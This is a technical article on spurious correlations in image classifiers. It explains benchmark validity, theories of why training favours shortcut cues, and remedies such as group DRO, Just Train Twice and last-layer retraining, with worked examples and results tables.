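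Rammohan and colleagues suspect that this happens with iFAM, a method that learns from the training images where to look. Its worst-group accuracy was 100% on the 1% of test images with the most central birds and 81.8% on the 1% with the least central ones. The accuracy of their own method fell less, from 83.3% to 72.7%. But 1% of the test set is only about 58 images, divided among four groups. Nine correct out of eleven is 81.8% and eight out of eleven is 72.7%, so the two methods may differ by only one image on the least central birds. The experiment with the squares is much better evidence of the centre bias.

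### Combinations inside a group

Each of the four groups contains finer combinations. Waterbirds on land, for example, include both waterfowl and seabirds. Jo and colleagues changed the benchmark so that the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Worst-group accuracy dropped a lot for two of the methods, from 89.2% to 79.1% for LISA, which blends training images, and from 90.3% to 84.4% for PDE, which starts with a balanced set and adds data in stages.

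Group DRO seemed to improve, from 90.6% to 91.7%. Jo and colleagues attribute the apparent gain to the label errors, since the mislabelled landbirds are neither seabirds nor waterfowl and no longer count against the model. Group DRO also got worse when compared with its 94.1% on corrected labels.

The effect was much larger on CelebA. When the blond men in training wore no glasses and those in testing did, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 59.8%. Glasses have nothing to do with hair colour, and the four usual groups aren't based on them. A model can therefore score well on every group the researchers defined and still fail on a combination within one of them.

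### Three tests for a benchmark

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, asked what a benchmark must do to be useful for comparing remedies. They propose three tests:

- **ERM failure.** Standard training must produce clearly different accuracies on different groups. Otherwise there is nothing to remedy.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
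- **Convergent validity.** Benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty should produce similar results, and the agreement should weaken as the difficulties diverge.

The third test requires a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious cue. A count of how often cue and label occur together can't provide it, since a model may not use the cue, so Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once in the standard way and once with extra weight on images from small groups, which discourages reliance on the cue. They then compare how well the two models predict the correct labels in the worst test group:

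K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, standard model) ]

If K is well above zero, discouraging use of the cue helps a lot, so the cue was a large part of the difficulty. If K is near zero or negative, the difficulty has another source. The measure gives sensible results when the researchers alter Waterbirds. Adding noise to the backgrounds lowers K, and adding noise to the birds raises it. Replacing the water and forest scenes with city and farm scenes, to make Citybirds, leaves K at 1.32.

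In the following table, spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. The last column shows how strongly agreement with other benchmarks declines as their K values diverge, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |
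| ImageNetBG (objects and backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

Waterbirds passes all three tests and ties with Citybirds for the highest convergent validity among the benchmarks compared. ImageNetBG fails all three, though the version Bell and colleagues tested has no background labels, so its groups could not have shown whether a model relies on backgrounds. CelebA also passes all three, but Bell and colleagues want researchers to stop using it as a benchmark because it relies on outside annotators sorting people into two genders.

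Waterbirds passes the tests but can still be a poor guide to other problems. Bell and colleagues examined Yang and colleagues' published results for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which retrains only the last layer of a network on data with groups of equal size. It was second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass, rock and water. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

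A possible explanation is that NICO++ has a K of −0.47, which means its worst groups are hard for reasons other than the cue, so a remedy for shortcuts has little to correct. Worst-group accuracy averaged across the methods was 37.8% on NICO++, compared with 78.4% on Waterbirds.

The exact ranks are less reliable than the general disagreement. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA came first on Waterbirds and simple reweighting came first on Citybirds, although the two benchmarks have the same K and differ only in their backgrounds. They recommend that developers compute K for their own data and choose the method that does best on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result on five of the eight datasets they tested, usually by a small margin.

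K also depends on the model. Bell and colleagues computed it for image benchmarks with a ResNet-50, the network that Sagawa and colleagues had used. Better features might make the birds easier to recognise and the cue less useful, which would lower K on the same images.

### Pretrained models in 2026

Newer pretrained features have closed most of the gap on the original benchmark. Rammohan and colleagues left DINOv2 unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its features, without group labels. Worst-group accuracy on whole images was 72.7% with the smallest DINOv2 model (21 million parameters) and 92.8% with the largest (1.1 billion). Cropping a square chosen by attention from the full-resolution photograph raised this to 94.9%.

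These scores are near or above the 93% that a model classifying every bird correctly is estimated to score, so the standard version of Waterbirds no longer separates the best systems well. But the largest DINOv2 model is still vulnerable to other shortcuts. With the same kind of classifier, its worst-group accuracy was only 52.4% on the harder of two versions of Spawrious, another benchmark of spurious correlations.

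CLIP does much worse than DINOv2 on Waterbirds, and its results show how much the exceptions in the training set matter. Zaazou and Thomas tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same type, with the usual 95% cue and with a perfect one. All the figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Model and training | Cue holds in 95% of images | Cue holds in all images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear classifier on fixed features | 61.6% | 24.5% |
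| CLIP, fine-tuned | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| SigLIP 2, linear classifier on fixed features | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| SigLIP 2, fine-tuned | 70.3% | 19.4% |

The exceptions make up only 5% of the training images, but removing them lowers worst-group accuracy by between 37 and 51 points. Without them, the background is a perfect cue, like the one in the tank story, and nothing in the training data favours the bird over the background. The models still get about a fifth of the worst group right, which must be due to their pretrained features.

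Researchers can also test such a model without training it on Waterbirds. The model compares the image with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird", and chooses the closer one. In this test, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% and SigLIP 2 had 50.9%. Any reliance on the background must come from the models' original training on captioned images, not from the benchmark's lopsided training set.

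The background explains part of this low score. When Rammohan and colleagues tested a larger CLIP-type model, cropping the image around the bird raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 64.5%. The class names may explain the rest. "Landbird" is not an everyday term, and a caption that mentions a waterbird probably belongs to a picture with water in it. The same model scored 88.8% at telling cats from dogs in misleading settings, a task with familiar class names.

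Zaazou and Thomas looked for a cause in how these models represent a scene. They compared a model's internal vector for an object on a background with the sum of its vectors for the object alone and the background alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.66 for a DINOv2 model of similar size. In CLIP and SigLIP 2, the background therefore remains a strong and nearly separate component of the representation that a classifier can easily use.

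This fits DINOv2's better results on Waterbirds, but it can't be the whole explanation. SigLIP 2 has higher similarity than CLIP, the other captioned model, yet it did better than CLIP with fixed features and the 95% cue. A separate background component should also be easy for a classifier to ignore if the training data favored doing so.

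## Why training prefers the easier cue

Standard training does not penalise a classifier for using a background cue, and often rewards it when the data are lopsided. The simplest reason is that the cue adds information when the core feature is hard to make out, so a rule that uses both gets more answers right on average. But training also favours the cue in tasks where the core feature alone would give a perfect score, which is harder to explain.

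### A case worked by hand

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature x equals y plus standard normal noise, like a blurred view of the animal. The cue a equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, independently of the noise in x.

The rule with the best average accuracy picks whichever label is more probable given x and a. By Bayes' theorem, the logarithm of the odds is a sum of two terms:

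log [P(y = +1 | x, a) / P(y = −1 | x, a)] = 2x + 2.94a

The 2x comes from the two normal curves, since (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x. The 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 0.95/0.05. The rule outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

When an example's label is +1 and the cue agrees with it, the rule is right if x is above −1.47. This requires the noise to be above −2.47, which happens 99.3% of the time. If the cue disagrees, x has to be above 1.47, so the noise has to be above 0.47, which happens 31.9% of the time. The percentages are the same for examples labelled −1.

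| Rule | Common combinations | Rare combinations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (2x + 2.94a) | 99.3% | 31.9% | 96.0% |
| Core feature alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Cue alone | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |

More training data of the same kind would not help. It would only bring the learned weights closer to 2 and 2.94, and a model with those weights misclassifies two-thirds of the rare combinations. Removing the cue raises accuracy on rare combinations by 52 points but lowers average accuracy by 12. Using the core feature alone is better only if the cue agrees with the label less than about 77% of the time in deployment.

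*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off between a model's reliance on the cue and its test loss, so relying on the cue can lower that loss as long as the test data resemble the training data.

A clearer core feature helps. Halving the noise's standard deviation raises the weight on x from 2 to 8, and the best rule then gets 90% of the rare combinations right. As the noise approaches zero, the cue stops affecting the answers. In practice, trained models often fail on rare combinations even when the core feature is perfectly clear, although the best rule would not. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label (apart from labelling errors), yet standard training gave a worst-group accuracy of 60%.

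### Simple features crowd out complex ones

One proposed cause is *simplicity bias*, a tendency of training to find simple rules even when better complex ones exist. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested for it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces in the boundary that a classifier has to draw to get the best accuracy from that feature. A feature that separates the classes at a single threshold is therefore simpler than one whose values alternate between the classes in five or seven bands.

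In the researchers' first dataset, one simple feature and 49 complex, five-band features each predicted the label perfectly. After training networks on it, they scrambled features in the test data to see which ones mattered. Scrambling all 49 complex features changed none of the predictions, but scrambling the simple one reduced the networks' accuracy to chance.

They then made the simple feature less reliable, so that it predicted only 95% of the labels, and paired it with seven-band features that predicted all of them. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test data. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks of the same sizes learned the seven-band features and reached 100%. Unlike in the case worked by hand, the shortcut here lowers average accuracy too. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not fix the problem.

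The effect also appeared in images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten zero on top of each picture of a car and a one on top of each picture of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, although one of them could distinguish the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to learn from.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers had no rigorous general definition of a feature, so they built artificial datasets like these, in which the features were easy to identify. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious cues are simple, and nobody has counted the straight pieces needed to separate real backgrounds, such as a lake and a bamboo forest.

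### Gradient starvation

Another explanation concerns what happens to the training signal once a network has learned the cue. Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for two classes is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

where the *margin* m is the label times the model's output. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a larger one means a more confident answer. The pull of an example on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). At a margin of 0 this is 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. Once a network classifies indoor cats confidently by their sofas, those pictures have little influence left with which to teach it about ears and whiskers.

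*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for this effect, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) developed the theory. Its main theorem covers two features that interact during training, in a very wide network whose behaviour is nearly linear in its weights. If one feature is stronger than the other, strengthening it further reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

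The simplest demonstration uses points on a plane in two curved clusters. When no straight line could separate the clusters, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow straight gap between the clusters. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the data. A penalty on the square of the network's outputs, which the paper calls *spectral decoupling*, restored the curved boundary, but longer training, a different optimiser and standard regularisation did not.

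The paper's results on coloured digits are weak evidence for starvation. The model must separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images. But a quarter of the labels are wrong, so the shape of the digit predicts only 75% of them, which makes colour the more reliable feature in training. As in the case worked by hand, a model that maximised average accuracy would rely on colour even without starvation.

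The CelebA result is more convincing because hair colour determines the label there. Spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy dropped from 94.6% to 91.6%. To get this result, the researchers tuned four settings, separately for blond and dark hair.

Gradient starvation alone can't explain why training on exceptions doesn't correct a model. An outdoor cat that the network misclassifies as a dog has a negative margin, so it contributes a large gradient for as long as the network gets it wrong. Something else must let the network fit the outdoor cats without learning what a cat looks like.

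### Large margins and the cost of a rule

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, offer an explanation based on margins. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins after every answer is right. For a linear model on data that it can classify perfectly, training moves the weights towards the direction of the *max-margin* solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

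The shortest weight vector may rely on the cue, as a small example shows. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the cue is +10 or −10. A weight of 1 on the core feature gives every example a margin of 1, with a squared length of 1. A weight of 0.1 on the cue gives the common combinations the same margin with a squared length of only 0.01, but it gives the exceptions a margin of −1.

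The model can correct the exceptions by using noise, meaning irrelevant details that identify individual pictures. Suppose each example has a noise vector of squared length 1,000, at right angles to all the others. Raising one exception's margin from −1 to +1 then adds 4/1,000, or 0.004, to the squared length of the weight vector. With ten exceptions the total is 0.05, far below the 1 required to use the core feature. There would have to be about 250 exceptions before using the core feature gave the smaller total. The noise weights don't help with new examples, so the model fails on new exceptions even after fitting the old ones perfectly.

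Puli and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs: a perfect core feature, a cue ten times as large that matched the label 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy was under 40%. It classified about 90% of the common combinations correctly, but only about 30% of the rare ones. A rule that used only the core feature would have made no errors.

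If large margins are the cause, limiting them should help. Puli and colleagues proved that when a linear model on this task has fewer inputs than training examples, the only way to give every example the same margin is to use the core feature alone. A loss that stops rewarding margins beyond a certain size gave nearly perfect test accuracy on the linear task. On Waterbirds, four losses of this kind reached worst-group accuracies of 75.9% to 80.5%, compared with 70.8% for standard training. The models still misclassified about a fifth of the worst group, so margins are probably only part of the explanation for real images.

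The comparison also depends on tuning. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight penalty shifted the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both help by restraining the margins. But worst-group accuracy fell when Sagawa and colleagues applied a much stronger weight penalty in their 2019 experiments. Restraining the margins evidently isn't enough if the penalty also stops the model from fitting the exceptions.

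### Model size and memorised exceptions

A model can correct exceptions easily only if it can memorise them, so larger models might be worse. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested this by varying model size while giving extra weight to examples from small groups, so that each group counted equally in training.

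| Benchmark | Best small model, worst-group accuracy | Models large enough to fit every training example |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 74.4% | Below 40% for the largest |
| Waterbirds | 73.4% | 57.6% at best |

Average accuracy, by contrast, improved with model size. Without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size, so in these experiments a larger size stops the extra weight from working but does not create the shortcut. A large model can reach almost zero loss on every group, and a large linear model reaches the same max-margin solution whatever the weights.

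Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that memorise few examples. In the case worked by hand, a rule based on the cue alone gets 50 of the 1,000 training examples wrong, while a rule based on the core feature alone gets about 159 wrong because of the noise. A model that has to fit all 1,000 can use the cue and memorise 50 exceptions, or use the core feature and memorise about 159 blurred animals, so using the cue requires less memorisation.

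They proved a version of this for a linear model with the same core feature, a noise-free cue and 2,000 common combinations for every rare one. A reweighted model misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group when it has no noise inputs to memorise with, but at least two-thirds when it has enough of them. In simulations, increasing the model's size no longer did harm when they balanced the groups or replaced the cue with noise.

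### Where the explanations conflict

In all four explanations, the model uses the cue to fit common combinations and gains little from also learning the core feature. The explanations differ on why training favors the cue.

Simplicity can't explain why the network prefers the cue in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, because the cue and the core feature each need only a single threshold. They also argue that simplicity bias describes only the early part of training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn the better feature later. But their cue was ten times larger than the core feature, which makes it easier to learn in another sense. Both experiments use a cue designed to be easy, so neither can show what makes a real background easy to learn.

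The two papers also seem to contradict each other about margins. Shah and colleagues found that networks chose a boundary close to the data even though a boundary based on all the features would have left more room, so the networks seemed to give up margin for simplicity. Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for easier cues to the pursuit of margin. The two accounts are probably compatible because, as *Gradient Starvation* points out, a margin can be large in a network's internal features and small in the input. But the theorems of Puli and colleagues cover only linear models, so they can't confirm this for deep networks.

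Both theories predict that spectral decoupling will work, so its success doesn't show which is right. Its penalty on large outputs limits the margins and also keeps a strong feature from starving a weak one. But Puli and colleagues showed that their linear task violates an assumption of the starvation theory, and the penalty still works there. This supports the margin theory, at least for linear models.

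The disagreement about size is smaller than it looks. The linear model with the shortcut had 300 weights and 1,000 training examples, so by the usual definition it was not overparameterized. But only about 100 of those examples were exceptions, and the 298 noise inputs were more than enough to memorise them. The important factor seems to be whether a model has enough weights to memorise the exceptions, which may take far fewer than memorising the whole training set. The core features also differ. In the theory of Sagawa and colleagues, the core feature is noisy, so the cue improves average accuracy, while in the linear task of Puli and colleagues the cue adds nothing.

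### Core features that the last layer underuses

A network can misclassify waterbirds in forests and still contain most of the information it needs to classify them correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird to different degrees. They then measured each network's worst-group accuracy on the usual images and on birds against plain grey.

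| Training images | Usual test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in all | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background recognised birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on birds on grey. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output for a whole picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately, much like 2x + 2.94a. The last layer adds the evidence from both but gives the background too much weight.

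The network in the bottom row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned the link between birds and scenery from those images, yet it scored just 75.2% on the usual test. Some errors on Waterbirds may therefore come from backgrounds interfering with classification in other ways. These networks also started from pretrained features, which may already have captured what birds look like before training on Waterbirds.

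To remove the effect of pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues ran a second experiment on networks trained from scratch. They used stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a zero or one at the top as the cue and another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle at the bottom as the core feature. When the cue matched the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal features, using data in which the cue was uninformative. This classifier recovered the core feature with high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for vehicles, the most complex of the three. When the cue held in only 99% of the network's training images, the classifier came close to the best possible accuracy on vehicles too.

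Shah and colleagues had measured only the networks' outputs in their own experiment with stacked images, and only with a perfect cue, so the results are compatible. But they limit the strong claim that a cue prevents a network from learning anything else. That can happen when the cue is perfect and the core feature is much harder to learn, and Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built further examples. In many less extreme cases the network still learns the core feature, which is why retraining only the last layer can help.

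### Labels from a weaker model

Sometimes a model's training labels come from another model, which may itself rely on a shortcut. In *weak-to-strong* training, a weaker "teacher" learns from a small labelled set and then labels a larger set for a stronger "student". Researchers study this partly because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) examined when the student improves on a teacher that relies on a shortcut.

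The answer depends on how common the minority group is in each set. Call its share ℓ in the teacher's labelled data, u in the unlabelled data and t in the test data. In the simplest version of their theory, the student represents the difference between groups in a way unrelated to the teacher's, and the unlabelled set is very large. Apart from a common factor, the squared error due to group imbalance is then

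teacher: (t − ℓ)² × M

student: (u − ℓ)² × M

where M measures how far apart the groups are in the teacher's representation. Suppose the minority group makes up 5% of the labelled data and 50% of the test data. The teacher's error is 0.2025 M. If the unlabelled data also have a 5% share, the student's error is zero. If they are balanced, the student's error is 0.2025 M, so it inherits the whole problem. (It may still beat the teacher overall, because it is less affected by random errors in the original labels.)

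Balancing the unlabelled set can hurt a student whose teacher was trained on imbalanced data, even though balanced data usually help. A regression is most accurate near the average of its training data. A student that can't reproduce the teacher's separate treatment of each group learns the teacher's average behaviour over the unlabelled set. If that set has the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data, this average falls where the teacher is most accurate. Adding rare examples moves it towards cases that the teacher labels badly. If the teacher's training data are balanced but the unlabelled set isn't, the student acquires an error that the teacher didn't have.

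Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and three other image benchmarks, using different pairs of five pretrained models. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, the student's gain over the teacher grew as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on the benchmark's imbalanced data, the student outperformed it if the unlabelled data were equally imbalanced, but this gain shrank as the unlabelled data became more balanced.

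These gains are relative to the teacher, so a student can clearly outperform its teacher and still do badly on rare combinations. The experiments trained only a classifier on top of fixed features, and the theory covers regression with labels that depend only on the core feature. Neither shows what would happen if the student could change its features to imitate the teacher's shortcut.

Liu and colleagues also tried retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by an average of 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. When the teacher was trained on imbalanced data but the unlabelled data was balanced, the confident examples under-represented the minority group. Discarding these rare combinations helped the student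 because the teacher had mislabelled so many of them.

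## Correcting a shortcut with and without group labels

A developer who knows that a bird classifier relies on the background can correct this with one of several training methods that work well on Waterbirds. The methods differ mainly in what the developer has to know beforehand. Some need a group label for every training image. Others train without them, but most of these still use some group labels to choose settings such as the length of training. If nobody has noticed the shortcut, there are no group labels, and the developer first has to find out what the model relies on.

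### Group DRO

Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a small group has little effect on the result. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L_g for the average loss on the training examples of group g. Every training example needs a group label, but the model doesn't need one to classify a new picture.

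An earlier algorithm trained on the single worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable under some settings. Their version gives each group a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually. At each step it picks a group at random, draws an example from it and updates the group's weight:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η × loss on the example)

It then divides all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and adjusts the model in proportion to q_g to reduce the loss on that example. The step size η is 0.01 by default.

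Suppose the four groups in the pet collection start with weights of 0.25, and the algorithm draws an outdoor cat with a loss of 2.0. The weight for outdoor cats becomes 0.25 × e^0.02 = 0.25505. The four weights then add up to 1.00505, and dividing by that sum gives outdoor cats a weight of 0.2538 and each of the other groups 0.2487. One step changes the weights very little, but the changes compound. If the loss stayed at 2.0 for outdoor cats and 0.1 for the other groups, outdoor cats would have a weight of 0.69 after 100 draws from each group. In practice, their loss falls as the model learns from them, and their weight then stops growing.

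For convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm's expected error after T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, but the algorithm worked well in the experiments and took less than 5% longer than standard training.

### Why group DRO needs regularisation

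With ordinary training settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where it did no better than standard training, which also reached 41.1%. A large network can memorise the exceptions, bringing every group's loss close to zero. This meets the objective even if the network still uses the background.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting every training example, either by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than usual or by ending training after a single pass through the data.

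| Training on Waterbirds | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Group DRO benefits from the same restrictions that badly hurt standard training. A restricted network has to get some training images wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty, standard training got most of its worst group wrong even in training, while group DRO got 97.5% of its worst group right. Group DRO's average accuracy fell only slightly, from 97.4% to 96.6% with the penalty and to 93.2% with early stopping.

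Small groups are also easier to overfit. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a setting the developer chooses. C = 2 did best on the validation set. It adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell to 93.7%.

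The group labels don't have to be exact. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses and an oval face, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% with standard training. A developer who knows the cue only roughly can therefore still get most of the benefit, at least when the substitute is as closely related to the cue as lipstick is to gender.

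### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. In Waterbirds, each image of a waterbird on land then counts about 21 times as much as it would in an average over all images (4,795 images divided by 4 groups × 56 images in this group). Developers often do this by sampling training examples equally from each group.

Sagawa and colleagues compared reweighting with group DRO after tuning both. On Waterbirds, reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% and group DRO 91.4%. The standard errors were 1.3 and 1.1 points, so the gap is only about twice its standard error. The gap was much larger on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, where reweighting scored 64.8%, slightly below standard training, and group DRO scored 77.7%. Giving groups equal weight doesn't give them equal loss, because some are harder to learn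 than others. On MultiNLI, the fixed weights seem to have emphasized the rarest group so much that the model did badly on others.

With a convex loss, some set of fixed weights always produces the same model as group DRO, but with a neural network there may be no such set. Sagawa and colleagues constructed an example with two data points where the lowest achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

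Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. The background no longer predicts the label in the remaining images, so a network can't use it to fit most of them and memorise the rest. Reweighting still allows this, since it keeps all the images and changes only how much each one counts. But subsampling throws away 95% of the data, including most of the variety among ordinary landbirds.

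### Just Train Twice

All these methods need a group label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's own mistakes instead. The developer trains a first model in the standard way but stops before it can memorise the exceptions. The training images it gets wrong form an error set. The developer then trains a second model from scratch on the same data, with every image in the error set repeated many times. For Waterbirds, the best settings were 60 passes through the training data for the first model and 100 copies of each image in the error set for the second.

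JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% and an average accuracy of 93.3%. Its error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. This group made up 19% of the error set but only about 1% of the training data.

However, about half of the error set was waterbirds on water, a common combination. The first model probably got them wrong because there are fewer waterbirds than landbirds overall. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, and using group labels to repeat only the true exceptions gave just 75.9%. Part of JTT's success on Waterbirds therefore comes from correcting the shortage of waterbirds rather than the shortcut. The choice of individual images hardly mattered, since replacing each error with a random image from the same group still gave 86.0%.

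Liu and colleagues compared JTT with two other methods that train without group labels. CVaR DRO focuses on the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. Learning from Failure trains two models side by side. The first is deliberately biased towards easy examples, and the second is trained with extra weight on examples that are hard for the first. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for two ways of choosing the settings.

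| Method | Group labels in training | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 72.6% | Not reported |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 62.0% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | Not reported |

Choosing settings by worst-group accuracy requires group labels on the validation images. Without them, a developer would normally choose by average accuracy, and JTT would lose almost all of its advantage. Average accuracy tends to favour longer training and a weaker penalty on large weights, and under these conditions a network can memorise the exceptions. JTT doesn't need group labels on the training set, but someone still has to know what the cue is and label the validation set.

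CVaR DRO seems to do worse than JTT because it keeps changing which examples it prioritizes. Waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of its high-loss examples, depending on the stage of training. When the researchers made JTT recalculate its error set every ten passes, its worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it recalculated every 50 passes.

### Why standard training scores 60.0% or 72.6%

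The standard-training baseline on Waterbirds is 60.0% in the first table above and 72.6% in the second. Both papers used a pretrained ResNet-50 with the same learning rate and the same penalty on large weights. But Sagawa and colleagues trained for the full 300 passes through the training data to get 60.0%, while Liu and colleagues kept the version of the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so their baseline also benefits from group labels.

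This explains only part of the gap. When Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings and stopping point in the same way, standard training still reached only 63.7%. Liu and colleagues updated their network after every 64 images instead of every 128, which may have helped. Results also vary between runs. Neither paper explains the remaining nine points. The later baselines from Puli and colleagues and from Kirichenko and colleagues are closer to the higher figure.

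JTT's gain is 14 points over its own baseline but would be 27 points over the lower one. A gain means little unless the baseline comes from the same paper and the researchers chose its settings as carefully as the new method's. The 91.4% for group DRO in the second table isn't fully comparable with the other results either, because Liu and colleagues copied it from the earlier paper instead of running the method.

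### Retraining the last layer

A network often represents the core feature well even when its answers depend on the cue, so correcting the last layer may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues call this Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). The developer trains a network in the standard way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Only this small set needs group labels. In their experiments, retraining on a set one quarter the size of the training data gave results similar to group DRO.

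The images in the balanced set should be new to the network. If it has already memorised them, its loss on them is close to zero, and retraining has almost nothing to correct. But holding images back leaves fewer exceptions for training the original network. The smallest group also limits the size of the balanced set. In the pet collection, the set could have at most 100 pictures, 25 from each group, and a set that large would leave no exceptions for the original training.

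Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, try to get more out of the same labels. Their method also retrains the last layer, but on images without group labels, each with its own weight. It uses the group-labelled images only to decide what those weights should be. After each round of retraining, it estimates how a slightly higher weight on image i would change the loss on the labelled images of a group:

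influence of image i = −(gradient of the group's loss) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on image i)

A gradient is the direction of change in the last layer that raises a loss fastest. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, which accounts for how the whole layer would readjust. If the influence is negative, giving the image more weight would lower the group's loss, so the method increases that weight. Groups with high error rates count for more in this decision. The method would require far too much computation for a whole network but is manageable for one layer.

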